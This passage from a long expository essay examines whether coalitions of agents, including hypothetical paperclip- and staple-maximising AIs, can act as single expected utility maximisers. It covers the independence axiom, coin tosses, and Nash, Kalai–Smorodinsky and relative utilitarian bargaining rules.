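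Less than two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described a case in which the plan fails. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same utility function, but for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. Unlike with the cakes, an even split is worthless to both.

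Suppose a merged maximiser would have a 51 per cent chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 49 per cent chance if it pursued staples. With equal weights, paperclips have the higher expected utility, so it puts everything into paperclips. The staple AI can predict that a merger would leave it with no chance, so it refuses if it would have any chance without one. Changing the weights doesn't help. If staples get more than 51/49 times the weight of paperclips, the merged maximiser pursues only staples, and the paperclip AI refuses for the same reason. At exactly that ratio, the maximiser is indifferent between the two.

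A fair coin toss between the two goals would give the paperclip AI a 25.5 per cent chance of success and the staple AI 24.5 per cent. If war would leave each with 10 per cent, both gain from the toss. Dai wrote that the weaker AI should hold out for a chance close to 50 per cent, but the least it should accept depends on how it would fare in a war (the disagreement point).

### Why no maximiser prefers the toss

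*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) states the independence axiom in terms of coin tosses. If two coins have a side in common, a chooser must ignore that side when comparing them. Now suppose a coalition prefers a coin toss between paperclips and staples to getting either one for certain.

Getting paperclips for certain is the same as tossing a coin with paperclips on both sides. The coalition therefore prefers a coin with staples on one side and paperclips on the other to a coin with paperclips on both. Both coins have a paperclip side, so independence requires the coalition to prefer staples to paperclips. But the coalition also prefers the mixed coin to one with staples on both sides, so by the same reasoning it must prefer paperclips to staples, which contradicts the first preference.

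In expected utility theory, the utility of a fair coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their utilities, so it can't be higher than both.

Peter Diamond raised the problem as an objection to Harsanyi's theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's article. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives a numerical version of Diamond's case. One policy gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second person 0, and another does the reverse. With equal weights, the first policy and a fair coin toss between the two policies both score 1, so the sum ranks them equally. Diamond argued for the toss on grounds of fairness, because it gives the second person a chance.

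Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for society should meet "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs, and he took those standards to include the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* also reports Amartya Sen's 1976 answer that a higher standard of rationality need not include independence. In any case, Harsanyi's appeal would do little to persuade a coalition's members to merge. The staple AI isn't asking for fairness, and it will refuse the merger however rational the merged maximiser would be.

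### Tossing first and merging afterwards

Dai's two AIs could toss a coin that both trust and then build a maximiser of the winner's utility. The new AI would obey every axiom. In the discussion under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one participant proposed a general version. The members first agree on how much expected utility each should get, then on a procedure that delivers those amounts, with coin tosses if necessary, and always ends in a single maximiser. In a similar model in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, the policy chosen is the favourite of one person drawn at random, so each of Diamond's policies has an even chance.

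Another participant in the discussion accepted that the procedure works but found it unsatisfying, because the members have to choose the odds themselves and the resulting maximiser pursues only the winner's goal, not their joint preferences. The objection is correct about how to describe the coalition. Tossing first solves the practical problem of the merger, but the coalition made its most important choice before the coin landed, and no expected utility function over paperclips and staples explains why it preferred the toss.

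Indifference between the two goals does not explain why the coalition tosses a coin. With weights of 49 for paperclips and 51 for staples, the goals tie, and a maximiser could toss to choose between them. But if the chance of success with paperclips rises to 52 per cent, a maximiser with those weights pursues paperclips without a toss. The two AIs would still toss, because the staple AI would get nothing from a maximiser devoted to paperclips.

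### Public and secret tosses

Philipp Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that the coin toss appeals to people for reasons compatible with expected utility. In his example, an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's bargaining solution recommends a coin toss, but an arbitrator who satisfies the independence axiom cannot strictly prefer it.

Peitler points out that people may care how the arbitrator decides as well as who gets the item. The loser may feel better after a public toss than after a decision that gave them no chance, and the winner may enjoy the item more if the other person could have won it. If so, losing a toss and losing without one are different outcomes with different utilities, and a public toss can be better for both people than either direct award. A secret toss has no such effect, because neither person knows it took place. An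 arbitrator who obeys the axioms can therefore prefer a public toss, but can't strictly prefer a secret one.

Peitler adds that a coin is an obvious way to break a tie and a safeguard against a biased arbitrator, and that neither use conflicts with the axioms. He asks whether anyone would still give up expected utility for a toss once these reasons are set aside. He argues that fairness requires the arbitrator to give both people equal consideration, not equal chances. He cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. That figure is weak support, because most disputes can be decided on their merits, while the two people in his example have equal claims.

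His argument may well explain why a toss between two people seems fair. It doesn't apply to Dai's AIs, which care only about paperclips and staples, not about being treated well. For them a secret toss is as good as a public one, provided each can be sure it wasn't rigged. They want the toss because it gives them a chance of success, and without that chance they have no reason to join. A coalition needs its members' consent, whereas Peitler's arbitrator already has the power to decide.

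### After the coin has landed

If a coalition prefers a toss to either outcome, it faces a further problem after tossing. Suppose the coin comes up staples. The coalition can now pursue staples for certain or toss again, and by its own ranking another toss is better. The same is true after every later toss, so it keeps tossing and never makes a staple. If each toss costs a penny, somebody could keep selling it tosses until its money ran out.

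*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 blog post, defends such preferences against this kind of exploitation. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from his other postulates, until some dropped it and found new, consistent geometries. The post bases its account of the best argument for independence on a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that a chooser must satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and if their choice at each stage depends only on what is still possible.

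The coalition that tosses for ever can't carry out its plan because it violates independence and considers only what is still possible. It could keep to the plan if it stopped looking only ahead. Edward McClennen developed this idea in 1990 as resolute choice, in which the chooser picks the best plan for the whole sequence and follows it even when a later step looks worse than an alternative. A resolute coalition tosses once and then makes staples, because it has already had its toss. The post concludes that independence is sufficient but not necessary to avoid exploitation.

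The post originally recommended another method, in which the chooser predicts their own later changes of mind and plans around them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that such a chooser can still pay for something they could have kept for free, and the author added a correction. Thornley also objected that the post doesn't address the existing arguments against resolute choice.

A coalition's ability to stay resolute depends partly on enforcement. Ngo points out that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to break the agreement. But the winner has an equally strong incentive to uphold it, an advantage that a single person trying to keep a resolution lacks. The members could also follow Dai's plan and hand over all their assets before the toss, so that the loser has nothing left to fight with.

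### A couple who keep to their plan

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, argues that some groups are right to violate independence. He imagines a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like much better than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They will move to California if he gets the offer. Otherwise they plan to move to Atlanta, because the chance of California already gave Bob the larger expected gain.

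California is common to both plans, so independence forbids the couple to prefer Boston when there is no job in prospect and Atlanta when there is. Garrabrant's alternative ranks lotteries by a geometric average of the members' expected utilities. When the members count equally, this amounts to multiplying their expected utilities, as Trent did with expected apples and expected berries. The following utilities produce the couple's choices:

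| | Alice | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

With no job in prospect, multiplying Alice's and Bob's utilities gives 3 × 1 = 3 for Atlanta and 2 × 4 = 8 for Boston, which favours Boston. With an 80 per cent chance of California, a plan to fall back on Atlanta gives Alice an expected utility of 2.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 18.04. Falling back on Boston gives them 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6, so the product now favours Atlanta. Adding the utilities would favour Boston in both cases.

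Somebody might try to exploit the couple by waiting until the offer falls through and then charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because they still take into account the possible worlds in which Bob got his job, even though they know they don't live in one. In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, he says that every argument he knows for utility functions assumes that people stop caring about a possibility once they learn it didn't happen.

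One reader replied that the couple would do better with insurance, under which Bob would get Boston if the offer failed and more than compensate Alice for it. Garrabrant agrees that they should maximise a sum if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate. He chose a decision as large as where to spend a lifetime because compensating someone for it might be impossible.

Another reader suggested letting the couple's utility function depend on whether the job offer came. Atlanta after a failed application would then be a different outcome from Atlanta with no application, and could have a higher utility. This restores independence for the choices Garrabrant describes. But if the chance of an offer had been 20 per cent instead of 80, falling back on Atlanta would give each member an expected utility of 2.8, for a product of 7.84, while falling back on Boston would give Alice 2 and Bob 5.2, for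 a product of 10.4. The couple would then choose Boston after a failed application, even though the cities, the job and the lack of an offer would be the same.

To fit both choices, the function must also depend on how likely the offer was. *On The Independence Axiom* objects to this kind of repair in a note added after publication, on the familiar ground that adding enough detail to the outcomes can make any behaviour fit some utility function.

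## Bargaining solutions and whether one preference lies behind them

Members who refuse to maximise any combined utility function can still bargain over each decision as it comes. For two members, bargaining theory describes a negotiation by the utility pairs (u₁, u₂) they could reach together and by the disagreement point (d₁, d₂). A bargaining solution is a rule that picks an agreement, or several equally good ones, for every such negotiation. If the rule always picks the highest available pairs in one fixed ranking, the coalition chooses as a single agent would. Whether such a ranking exists depends on the rule and on what changes from one negotiation to the next.

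### Three rules for dividing the gains

In this notation, the product that Nash's rule maximises is (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, sets out the four axioms that Nash proved no other rule satisfies together:

- Pareto optimality: the agreement is not dominated.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both members get the same.
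- Scale invariance: multiplying one member's utilities by a positive number multiplies that member's result by the same number and changes nothing else.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the agreement is still available, it remains the agreement. (Arrow's theorem on voting uses a different condition with the same name.)

To prove this, we can measure utility from the disagreement point and rescale it so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). The members can use lotteries, so every mixture of two available points is also available. All available points must then lie in the triangle where u₁ + u₂ is at most 2, because mixing a little of any point outside it into (1, 1) would give a product above 1. If the whole triangle were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the rule to select (1, 1). The actual problem is that triangle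 with some options missing and (1, 1) still present, so independence requires the rule to select (1, 1) again. Without symmetry, the rule may also maximise a weighted product, with the gains raised to powers such as 0.3 and 0.7.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. Let m₁ and m₂ be the most that each member could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. Their rule gives both members the same fraction of their best possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as it can:

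(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps Nash's first three axioms but replaces independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, if new options favour one member and leave the other's best possible result unchanged, the favoured member must not end up with less. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the members can reach (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.8) and any lottery over these. Nash's rule picks (0.8, 0.8). If (1, 0.76) becomes available, the second member can get at least as much as before at every level of the first member's utility, and the first member's best possible result is still 1. But Nash's rule now picks (1, 0.76), so the second member's utility falls from 0.8 to 0.76. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises both members' utilities from 0.8 to about 0.81.

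Relative utilitarianism maximises the sum of the same fractions, (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) + (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂). Peitler compares the three rules by scaling utilities so that each member's best possible gain is 1, then drawing a rectangle with opposite corners at the disagreement point and the agreement. Nash's rule maximises the rectangle's area, relative utilitarianism maximises its perimeter, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes it a square.

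### When the disagreement point moves

Suppose the apple lover and the berry lover can reach any utilities that add up to 1, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. Nash's rule maximises u₁u₂ and picks (0.5, 0.5). Now the apple lover finds another partner, who guarantees it 0.2. The disagreement point moves to (0.2, 0), so the rule maximises (u₁ − 0.2)u₂ and picks (0.6, 0.4). Both agreements were available both times, so the rule has reversed its ranking of them. Nash's rule maximises a single function for any fixed disagreement point, but that function changes when the disagreement point does.

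Trent's reversals have the same source if his members bargain again before every purchase and would keep the fruit they already have if they failed to agree. The disagreement point is then whatever Trent already holds, so only the new fruit counts as a gain, which is why Nash's rule led to the equal fixed split. When Trent starts with nothing, the product of the gains is 1 for the totals (1, 1) and 0.75 for (1.5, 0.5). When he starts with one apple, the products are 0 and 0.25, so (1.5, 0.5) now ranks higher.

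A coalition that kept its original disagreement point would buy different amounts of fruit from one that bargained afresh each day. Suppose a coalition starts with nothing and has $1 to spend when apples cost $0.50 and berries cost $1. It buys one apple and half a berry. The next day both fruits cost $1, and it has another $1 to spend. If the members bargain afresh, they buy half of each and end up with 1.5 apples and 1 berry. If they still measure gains from nothing, they spend $0.25 on apples and $0.75 on berries and end up with 1.25 of each.

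The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also produces the equal fixed split when the members bargain afresh. If they have M dollars, and apples cost p and berries cost q, their best possible gains are M/p apples and M/q berries. The rule gives each member the same fraction of their best possible gain, and the fraction that uses up the budget is one half.

### Losing options that nobody was going to take

In the earlier example, the utilities add up to 1 and the disagreement point is (0, 0). If the berry lover can no longer get more than 0.5, the old agreement, (0.5, 0.5), is still available, and Nash's rule keeps it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the berry lover's best possible result has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so the apple lover must now get twice as much as the berry lover. The agreement moves to (2/3, 1/3), which was available before the cap. This is a reversal with a fixed disagreement point, like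 that of Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator. If the two have a dollar to spend and apples and berries cost ten cents each, the same thing happens when the shop has only five berries in stock, and the berry lover gets three and a third berries instead of five.

Fruit in the cupboard can have the same effect as the cap. Suppose again that a quarrel would destroy all the fruit and both fruits cost $1. Nash's rule gives (1, 1) whether the coalition starts with $2 and no fruit or with one apple and $1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also gives (1, 1) from $2. But with one apple and $1, the coalition could have at most two apples or one berry, so the rule gives the apple lover twice as much and the totals are (4/3, 2/3). Whether this coalition has a utility function over totals therefore depends on the members' bargaining rule as well as on what they could lose in a quarrel.

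Lensberg presents a cap of this kind as the standard objection to independence. The cap removes only options that are good for one party, and independence assumes that losing them does not weaken that party's position. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) quotes the economist William Thomson, who asked in 1994 why the compromise shouldn't move against that party. Nash defended independence by arguing that two people who can agree on an option from a large set should find it easier to agree on the same option from a smaller one.

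Thomson's point is persuasive about negotiators, who do use options they don't expect to get as bargaining chips. Nash's defence works better for people who already judge the options together, because they would have fewer comparisons to agree on.

### When one ranking lies behind every agreement

Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, studied rules that pick a single point from every closed, bounded and convex set of positive utility pairs, with the disagreement point fixed at (0, 0). They proved that such a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if and only if it always picks the best point according to some fixed set of pairwise comparisons.

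The main step shows that independence excludes reversals. Suppose the rule picks x from one set and y from another, and both sets contain both points. The overlap of the two sets is also convex and contains x and y. Because the overlap can be formed by removing options from either set, independence requires the rule to pick x from it, as it did from the first set, and y, as it did from the second. Therefore x and y are the same point.

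Pairwise comparisons can still form a cycle. For two members, Peters and Wakker show that independence and Pareto optimality exclude cycles of three but not of four. They construct a rule that reveals a preference for (9, 1) over (4, 8), for (4, 8) over (8, 4), for (8, 4) over (1, 9), and for (1, 9) over (9, 1). Continuity excludes all such cycles. It means that a slight change in the available set never makes the agreement jump. A continuous, Pareto optimal rule for two members satisfies independence if and only if it maximises some function of their utilities that rises with each member's utility and ranks any mixture of two points above the worse of them.

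A weaker form of continuity, which applies only when both the sets and their undominated points change slightly, rules out cycles but doesn't guarantee a utility function. For example, the ranking behind a rule can be lexicographic, with absolute priority for the apple lover.

Peters and Wakker suggest that Nash may have been thinking of the two players as a single decision unit. Their theorem supports this reading because, for two members and a continuous, Pareto optimal rule, assuming independence amounts to assuming that the coalition has a utility function over gains. Nash's independence axiom therefore can't be used as evidence that real bargainers have such a function.

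In *Rationality of bargaining solutions* (1996), Sánchez Antón requires only that no other agreement be better for both members than the chosen one. Together with independence and the weaker continuity, this condition still guarantees a complete and transitive ranking. The result covers both Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule, which gives both members equal gains. Sánchez Antón also replaces continuity with monotonicity assumptions and obtains a result similar to one Walter Bossert published in 1994.

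The members may not endorse the ranking behind a rule. If one member can get up to 2 and the other up to 1, with no trade-off between them, the egalitarian rule picks (1, 1). For (1, 1) to be the only best point, the ranking must place it above (2, 1), even though (2, 1) is better for one member and worse for neither.

Nakada and Nakamura allow rules that pick several agreements at once, and use a version of independence adapted to ties. They show that an efficient and continuous rule satisfies this version if and only if it picks the agreements placed highest by a single complete, transitive and continuous ranking. If the rule must also be scale-invariant, it must maximise Nash's product, with or without weights. Multiplying a member's utilities by a constant adds a constant to the logarithms of those utilities. A ranking that stays the same under every such change can depend only on the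 differences between the logarithms of the members' utilities at two points. It must therefore compare weighted sums of logarithms, which rank points in the same order as weighted products.

If the members can't agree on the weights, they might reject an agreement only when another gives a higher product under every set of weights they consider reasonable. Nakada and Nakamura call rules of this kind coarse Nash solutions. Such a coalition can make the same choices as Schenone's traveller, and no utility function fits those choices. The preference behind them is incomplete, but it doesn't change from one menu to the next.

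Without lotteries, the available points may not form a convex set. Ok and Zhou (1999) prove in *Revealed Group Preferences on Non-Convex Choice Problems* that a single-valued rule then can't be both continuous and Pareto optimal on every problem. Suppose that only two agreements are worth considering. If the first gradually gets worse for both members until the second dominates it, the rule must end up picking the second. If instead the second gets worse until the first dominates it, the rule must end up picking the first. Between these extremes there is no intermediate agreement to pick, so the rule's choice must jump from one agreement to the other at some point.

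### Coalitions of three or more

When a coalition has three members, a rule can satisfy independence, Pareto optimality and full continuity and still produce cycles. Peters and Wakker show this by adapting an example that David Gale devised in 1960 for a shopper choosing among three goods. Through chains of choices, the resulting rule reveals a preference for giving nearly everything to the first member over giving it to the third, to the third over the second, and to the second over the first. Excluding cycles up to some fixed length isn't enough, because longer ones can remain. The only general remedy they offer is to assume that no cycle of any length occurs. The choices of three fruit lovers could therefore show no reversal in any pair and still not maximise any utility function.

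Lensberg (1987), in *Stability and Collective Rationality*, obtains a utility function by comparing groups of different sizes. He uses Harsanyi's axiom of bilateral stability. If three people reach an agreement and the third person's utility is held fixed, the other two face a bargaining problem of their own, and the rule must give them what the original agreement gave them. If it would give one of them more, that person could reject the original agreement and demand the difference.

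Lensberg proved that any continuous, Pareto optimal rule with this property maximises a sum f₁(u₁) + f₂(u₂) + …, with one increasing function for each member. Nash's rule is the case in which every function is a logarithm. The earlier study also shows that a version of stability for subgroups of any size can replace independence in Nash's theorem. Stability is a condition on what individuals would accept, not on the group's consistency, so it gives the members a better reason to end up with a common utility function.

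Peters and Wakker point out, however, that a sum of separate terms excludes interaction between the members, so the value the group puts on one person's gain cannot depend on how well another is doing. Moreover, bilateral stability restricts a coalition of two only if the same rule applies to larger groups.

Suppose that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number must multiply the agreement by that number. Lensberg shows that each function is then proportional to −u^(−r)/r for some r above −1, or to log u when r is 0. As r approaches −1, the rule approaches a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The weighted sum itself is not in Lensberg's family, because it can leave ties and Lensberg's rules always pick one agreement. With equal weights, the rule approaches maximising the utility of the worst-off member as r grows without limit.

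### A preference that may change with the menu

Peitler gives up the requirement of a single ranking. He calls a bargaining solution rational if the agreements it picks from each set are the best ones according to some expected-utility preference, but the preference may differ from one set to another. This has two consequences that he uses as axioms:

- No benefit of randomisation: an agreement that is optimal without lotteries is still optimal when lotteries become available.
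- Convexity: when lotteries are available, any lottery between two optimal agreements is optimal too.

Suppose each member can get any utility up to 1, but they can't both get more than 0.5. Nash's rule, extended to such sets, allows either (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (0.5, 0.5). If lotteries become available, both rules select only (0.75, 0.75). They therefore violate the first axiom. This is the earlier objection to coin tosses in another form. Peitler adds that both rules would favour tossing a coin for an indivisible item even if the toss carried almost any risk of destroying it.

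He proves that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies these two axioms together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and weaker forms of symmetry and independence. Under weak symmetry, if swapping the members leaves the problem unchanged, it must also leave the set of optimal agreements unchanged. Weak independence applies only when removing options doesn't change either member's best possible result.

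For two members, the proof resembles Nash's. It scales utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each member's best result is 1, and starts with a problem whose only undominated agreements are (1, x) and (x, 1). By symmetry, both are optimal. They remain optimal when lotteries are allowed, and every lottery between them is optimal too. These lotteries cover every available point where u₁ + u₂ = 1 + x. Any other problem with the same best results fits inside a problem of this kind where 1 + x equals the other problem's highest sum. By weak independence, the other problem's optimal agreements are the points with that sum.

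The preference behind relative utilitarianism changes whenever a member's best possible result changes. The following agreements all come from pairs with u₁ + u₂ of at most 1 and a disagreement point of (0, 0):

| Limit | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | Every pair that adds up to 1 |
| u₁ at most 0.6 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.375, 0.625) | (0.6, 0.4) |
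| u₂ at most 0.6 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.4, 0.6) |

Under relative utilitarianism, the limits reverse the choice between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), but in the opposite direction from the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. A member whose best possible outcome gets worse receives more weight, because each unit of utility is now a larger fraction of that best outcome.

Relative utilitarianism hardly restricts how the fruit lovers divide their money. If they would keep their holdings after a quarrel, their best possible gains are M/p apples and M/q berries. Buying x apples and y berries gives them fractions px/M and qy/M of those gains, which add up to (px + qy)/M, or 1 whenever they spend the whole budget. So every division of the money is optimal at every price. The rule weights each fruit in proportion to its price, so the weights change when prices do. The equal fixed split is therefore rational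 in Peitler's sense on every menu, but so is spending everything on apples one day and everything on berries the next. This is consistent with Trent's reversals, which show only that no single preference fits all the menus.

The indifference disappears if a quarrel would destroy the fruit. With one apple and $1, and both fruits at $1, the most apples possible is two and the most berries possible is one. The rule then maximises a/2 + b, which is 1.5 at (1, 1) but only 1.25 at (1.5, 0.5), so the rule no longer permits the fixed split.

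The rules also differ when bargaining power is unequal. Peitler characterises a version of relative utilitarianism in which each member's fraction has a weight. If the berry lover's weight is 0.7 and the apple lover's is 0.3, and they would keep their holdings, this rule spends all the money on berries at every price. If the same numbers are used as exponents in Nash's product, the berry lover gets 70 per cent of the money and the apple lover 30 per cent. A fixed split that reflects unequal power is therefore consistent with Nash's rule, if the members bargain afresh each time, but not with Peitler's weighted rule.

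Even with equal weights, the ties can lead to a bad outcome when the members have to reach an agreement by themselves. Peitler proves that no bargaining procedure can make every relative utilitarian agreement an equilibrium without also admitting a bad equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither member gains by changing only their own moves. Suppose that one equilibrium gives the apple lover the whole dollar and another gives it all to the berry lover. If each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, they may both get nothing. Neither gains by giving way alone, because the other would then get the whole dollar, so this outcome is also an equilibrium. Peitler's procedure avoids this by leading only to optimal agreements that are better for both members than the disagreement point. For the fruit lovers, it still allows every division of the money that gives each of them some fruit.

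## What a utility function must refer to in order to fit the fixed split

Peitler keeps the coalition rational by letting its preference change from one menu to the next. The alternative is to keep one utility function that depends on more than the totals of apples and berries. *Treaties vs Fusion* grants that such a function could fit Trent, but only if it were gerrymandered, meaning that its domain was redefined to fit the behaviour. The function would have to refer to the actions themselves.

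Some additions to the domain are justified, because people often care about more than what ends up in the cupboard, and a function that leaves out something they care about misrepresents their preferences. Some additions also make no difference. For instance, recording who receives each fruit has no effect here, because every apple goes to the apple lover anyway.

### What the coalition buys now

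Let x and y be the apples and berries the coalition buys now, whatever it already holds, and let α be a number between 0 and 1 that records the apple lover's bargaining power. The function is

x^α y^(1−α)

This is the Cobb–Douglas function that fitted Trent when he always started with nothing. Because it now ignores the fruit he already has, it also fits him when he starts with some. If he has 3 apples, 1 berry and $4 to spend, both fruits cost $1 each and α = 0.5, the function is highest when he buys two of each, as an equal split requires.

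An observer can work out α from a single purchase. If the coalition spends $3 out of $10 on apples, α is 0.3, and the function predicts that 30 per cent of every later budget will go on apples, whatever the prices and holdings. A single later purchase with a different split would refute the function.

The function fits the split only if each fruit's price stays the same however much the coalition buys. Suppose berries cost $1 each, and apples cost $1 each or $6 for a box of ten. With $10, a coalition that splits its money equally buys five of each, because the box costs more than the $5 available for apples. A coalition that maximised the function with α = 0.5 would instead buy the box and four berries, because the product of the quantities would be 40 rather than 25.

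No other function of purchases fits the split either. On another day the shop has no boxes, apples cost 50 cents and berries cost $1.25. The equal split now buys ten apples and four berries with its $10, although five of each would have cost only $8.75. The coalition has therefore chosen each of these two purchases when it could have had the other. To make each choice the only best one, a utility function of purchases alone would have to rank each purchase above the other, which is impossible.

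A function that fits both days has to refer to the money spent, for example by multiplying the dollars spent on apples by the dollars spent on berries. Dollars alone aren't enough, since a coalition that cared only about spending would be as content with one apple for $5 as with five apples for $5. The function must also use the amount of fruit to break ties. So Ziz was right that the function has to refer to the act, which in a shop with discounts is the act of paying.

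Neither member cares about the act of buying. Suppose apples and berries cost ten cents each, the coalition has a dollar, and a neighbour offers to put a hundred apples in the cupboard for one cent. Paying the cent out of the apple lover's half would leave the berry lover exactly as well off and the apple lover far better off. The apple lover wants the hundred apples whether they count as a gift or a purchase, but a function of purchases ranks the offer differently in each case. If they count as a gift, the coalition's purchases fall from 5 apples and 5 berries to 4.9 apples and 5 berries, so the function ranks accepting the offer below declining it. If they count as a purchase, the function ranks accepting far above declining.

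### Gains since the pact

A second candidate measures what each member has gained since they joined forces. If they held a₀ apples and b₀ berries on that day and now hold a and b, the function is

(a − a₀)^α (b − b₀)^(1−α)

Suppose they had no fruit when they made their pact and now have 3 apples and 1 berry. They have $4 to spend, both fruits cost $1, and α is 0.5. The function is highest at totals of 4 apples and 4 berries, so they would maximise it by buying 1 apple and 3 berries. Under the fixed split, they buy 2 of each and reach 5 apples and 3 berries. If they started with 9 apples and 1 berry instead, they would maximise the function by spending all $4 on berries.

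This function describes a coalition that keeps its original disagreement point. Its members make up for past imbalances, which a fixed split never does. Choosing a different a₀ and b₀ doesn't help, because once they are set, the function depends only on the totals. It fits the fixed split only if the coalition resets the baseline before every purchase, as members who bargain afresh do, and then it is the same as the previous function.

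Resetting the baseline before every purchase is at least a definite rule. Letting the observer choose the baseline after seeing what the coalition bought is much worse. If the coalition starts from (3, 1) with $4, its best purchase is two of each fruit for a baseline of (3, 1), 1 apple and 3 berries for (0, 0), and 3 apples and 1 berry for (4, 0). Every way of spending the $4 that includes some of each fruit is best for some baseline, so this observer can explain any such purchase afterwards but can't predict which one the coalition will make.

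Theories of how a planner should combine people's preferences have met the same difficulty. In Yves Sprumont's 2019 theory, the group's preferences may depend on a set of relevant outcomes that is given as part of the problem. Peitler and Schlag object in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024) that a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking that set.

They instead let the group's preference depend on the menu, but require that removing an option not change the ranking of the others if each member is indifferent between that option and some lottery over those that remain. Together with their other axioms, this requirement leaves only a form of relative utilitarianism that measures each member's gains from their worst option on the menu. The planner then has nothing to handpick, but the rule still only permits the fixed split and does not explain it.

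### Threats and bargaining power

So far α has been a constant. *Treaties vs Fusion* predicts that the members will occasionally scuffle to show their strength and demand a larger share. The same coalition might then buy 5 apples and 5 berries one week and 7 apples and 3 berries the next, at the same prices and with the same budget. To fit both weeks, the function has to take α as an input along with the purchases. "Seven apples and three berries when the apple lover's power is 0.7" is then a different outcome from the same fruit when its power is 0.5. The reversal disappears because the two outcomes are never options in the same choice.

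Whether the function predicts anything now depends on how an observer determines α. A charter might give the apple lover 70 per cent of the votes, or the observer might find out what each member would get from a fight. In either case the observer can know α before the coalition shops and predict its purchases after a shift in power. But an observer who infers α from each week's shopping will always find a value that fits and will learn nothing about the following week.

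The usual situation is in between, where somebody knows the members' weapons, allies and stocks of food and wants to know what α will be. To work that out, they need a theory of how the members bargain. The prediction then comes from that theory, and the utility function only records the result.

Comparisons between different levels of power are also meaningless, because the coalition's purchases don't determine how it ranks one balance of power against another. With $10 and both fruits at $1, its best purchase scores 5 when α is 0.5 and about 7.2 when α is 0.9. Taken literally, these scores mean that the coalition would prefer to be dominated by the apple lover. But multiplying the function by a positive quantity that depends only on α can reverse this ranking without changing any predicted purchase. The function therefore gives no guidance on whether to buy a padlock for the fruit cupboard,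 or on any other choice that would change the members' power. The members are most likely to fight over these choices, although each wants power only for the fruit it brings.

### Whole histories

The largest domain includes everything that happens from beginning to end. With this domain, any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function can return 1 if the creature does what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise.

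For a coalition, the construction starts with any rule that determines what it buys, given the past and the current menu. A history scores 1 if every purchase in it follows the rule, and 0 otherwise. Each time the coalition shops, following the rule keeps a score of 1 possible, while any other purchase makes the score permanently 0. This holds even when prices are random, because the coalition can follow its rule at any prices.

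This function has a small gap, because after one departure from the rule every continuation scores 0, and the function no longer favours following the rule. If the coalition will shop a hundred times, counting the purchases that follow the rule fixes this. Even after mistakes, following the rule from then on gives the highest count still possible, and each further departure lowers the count by one.

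The argument works for any rule, whether it is the fixed split or a practice of buying only berries on Tuesdays. An observer therefore can't use the function to predict what the coalition will buy, since they would already need to know that to tell which purchase earns the point.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction against Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that sufficiently capable AIs will look like expected utility maximisers. Yudkowsky reasons that other behaviour wastes resources in ways that humans could foresee. Richard Ngo examined the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and broadly sided with Shah. Ngo asks whether the outcomes in Yudkowsky's argument are snapshots of the world at one instant or whole histories.

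His test case is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are histories, the traveller may like round trips. If they are snapshots, the traveller seems to have paid $150 to end up in the same place, but the last snapshot differs from the first because the traveller is slightly older and remembers the journey. When snapshots include every detail, no sequence of choices is inconsistent, just as with histories.

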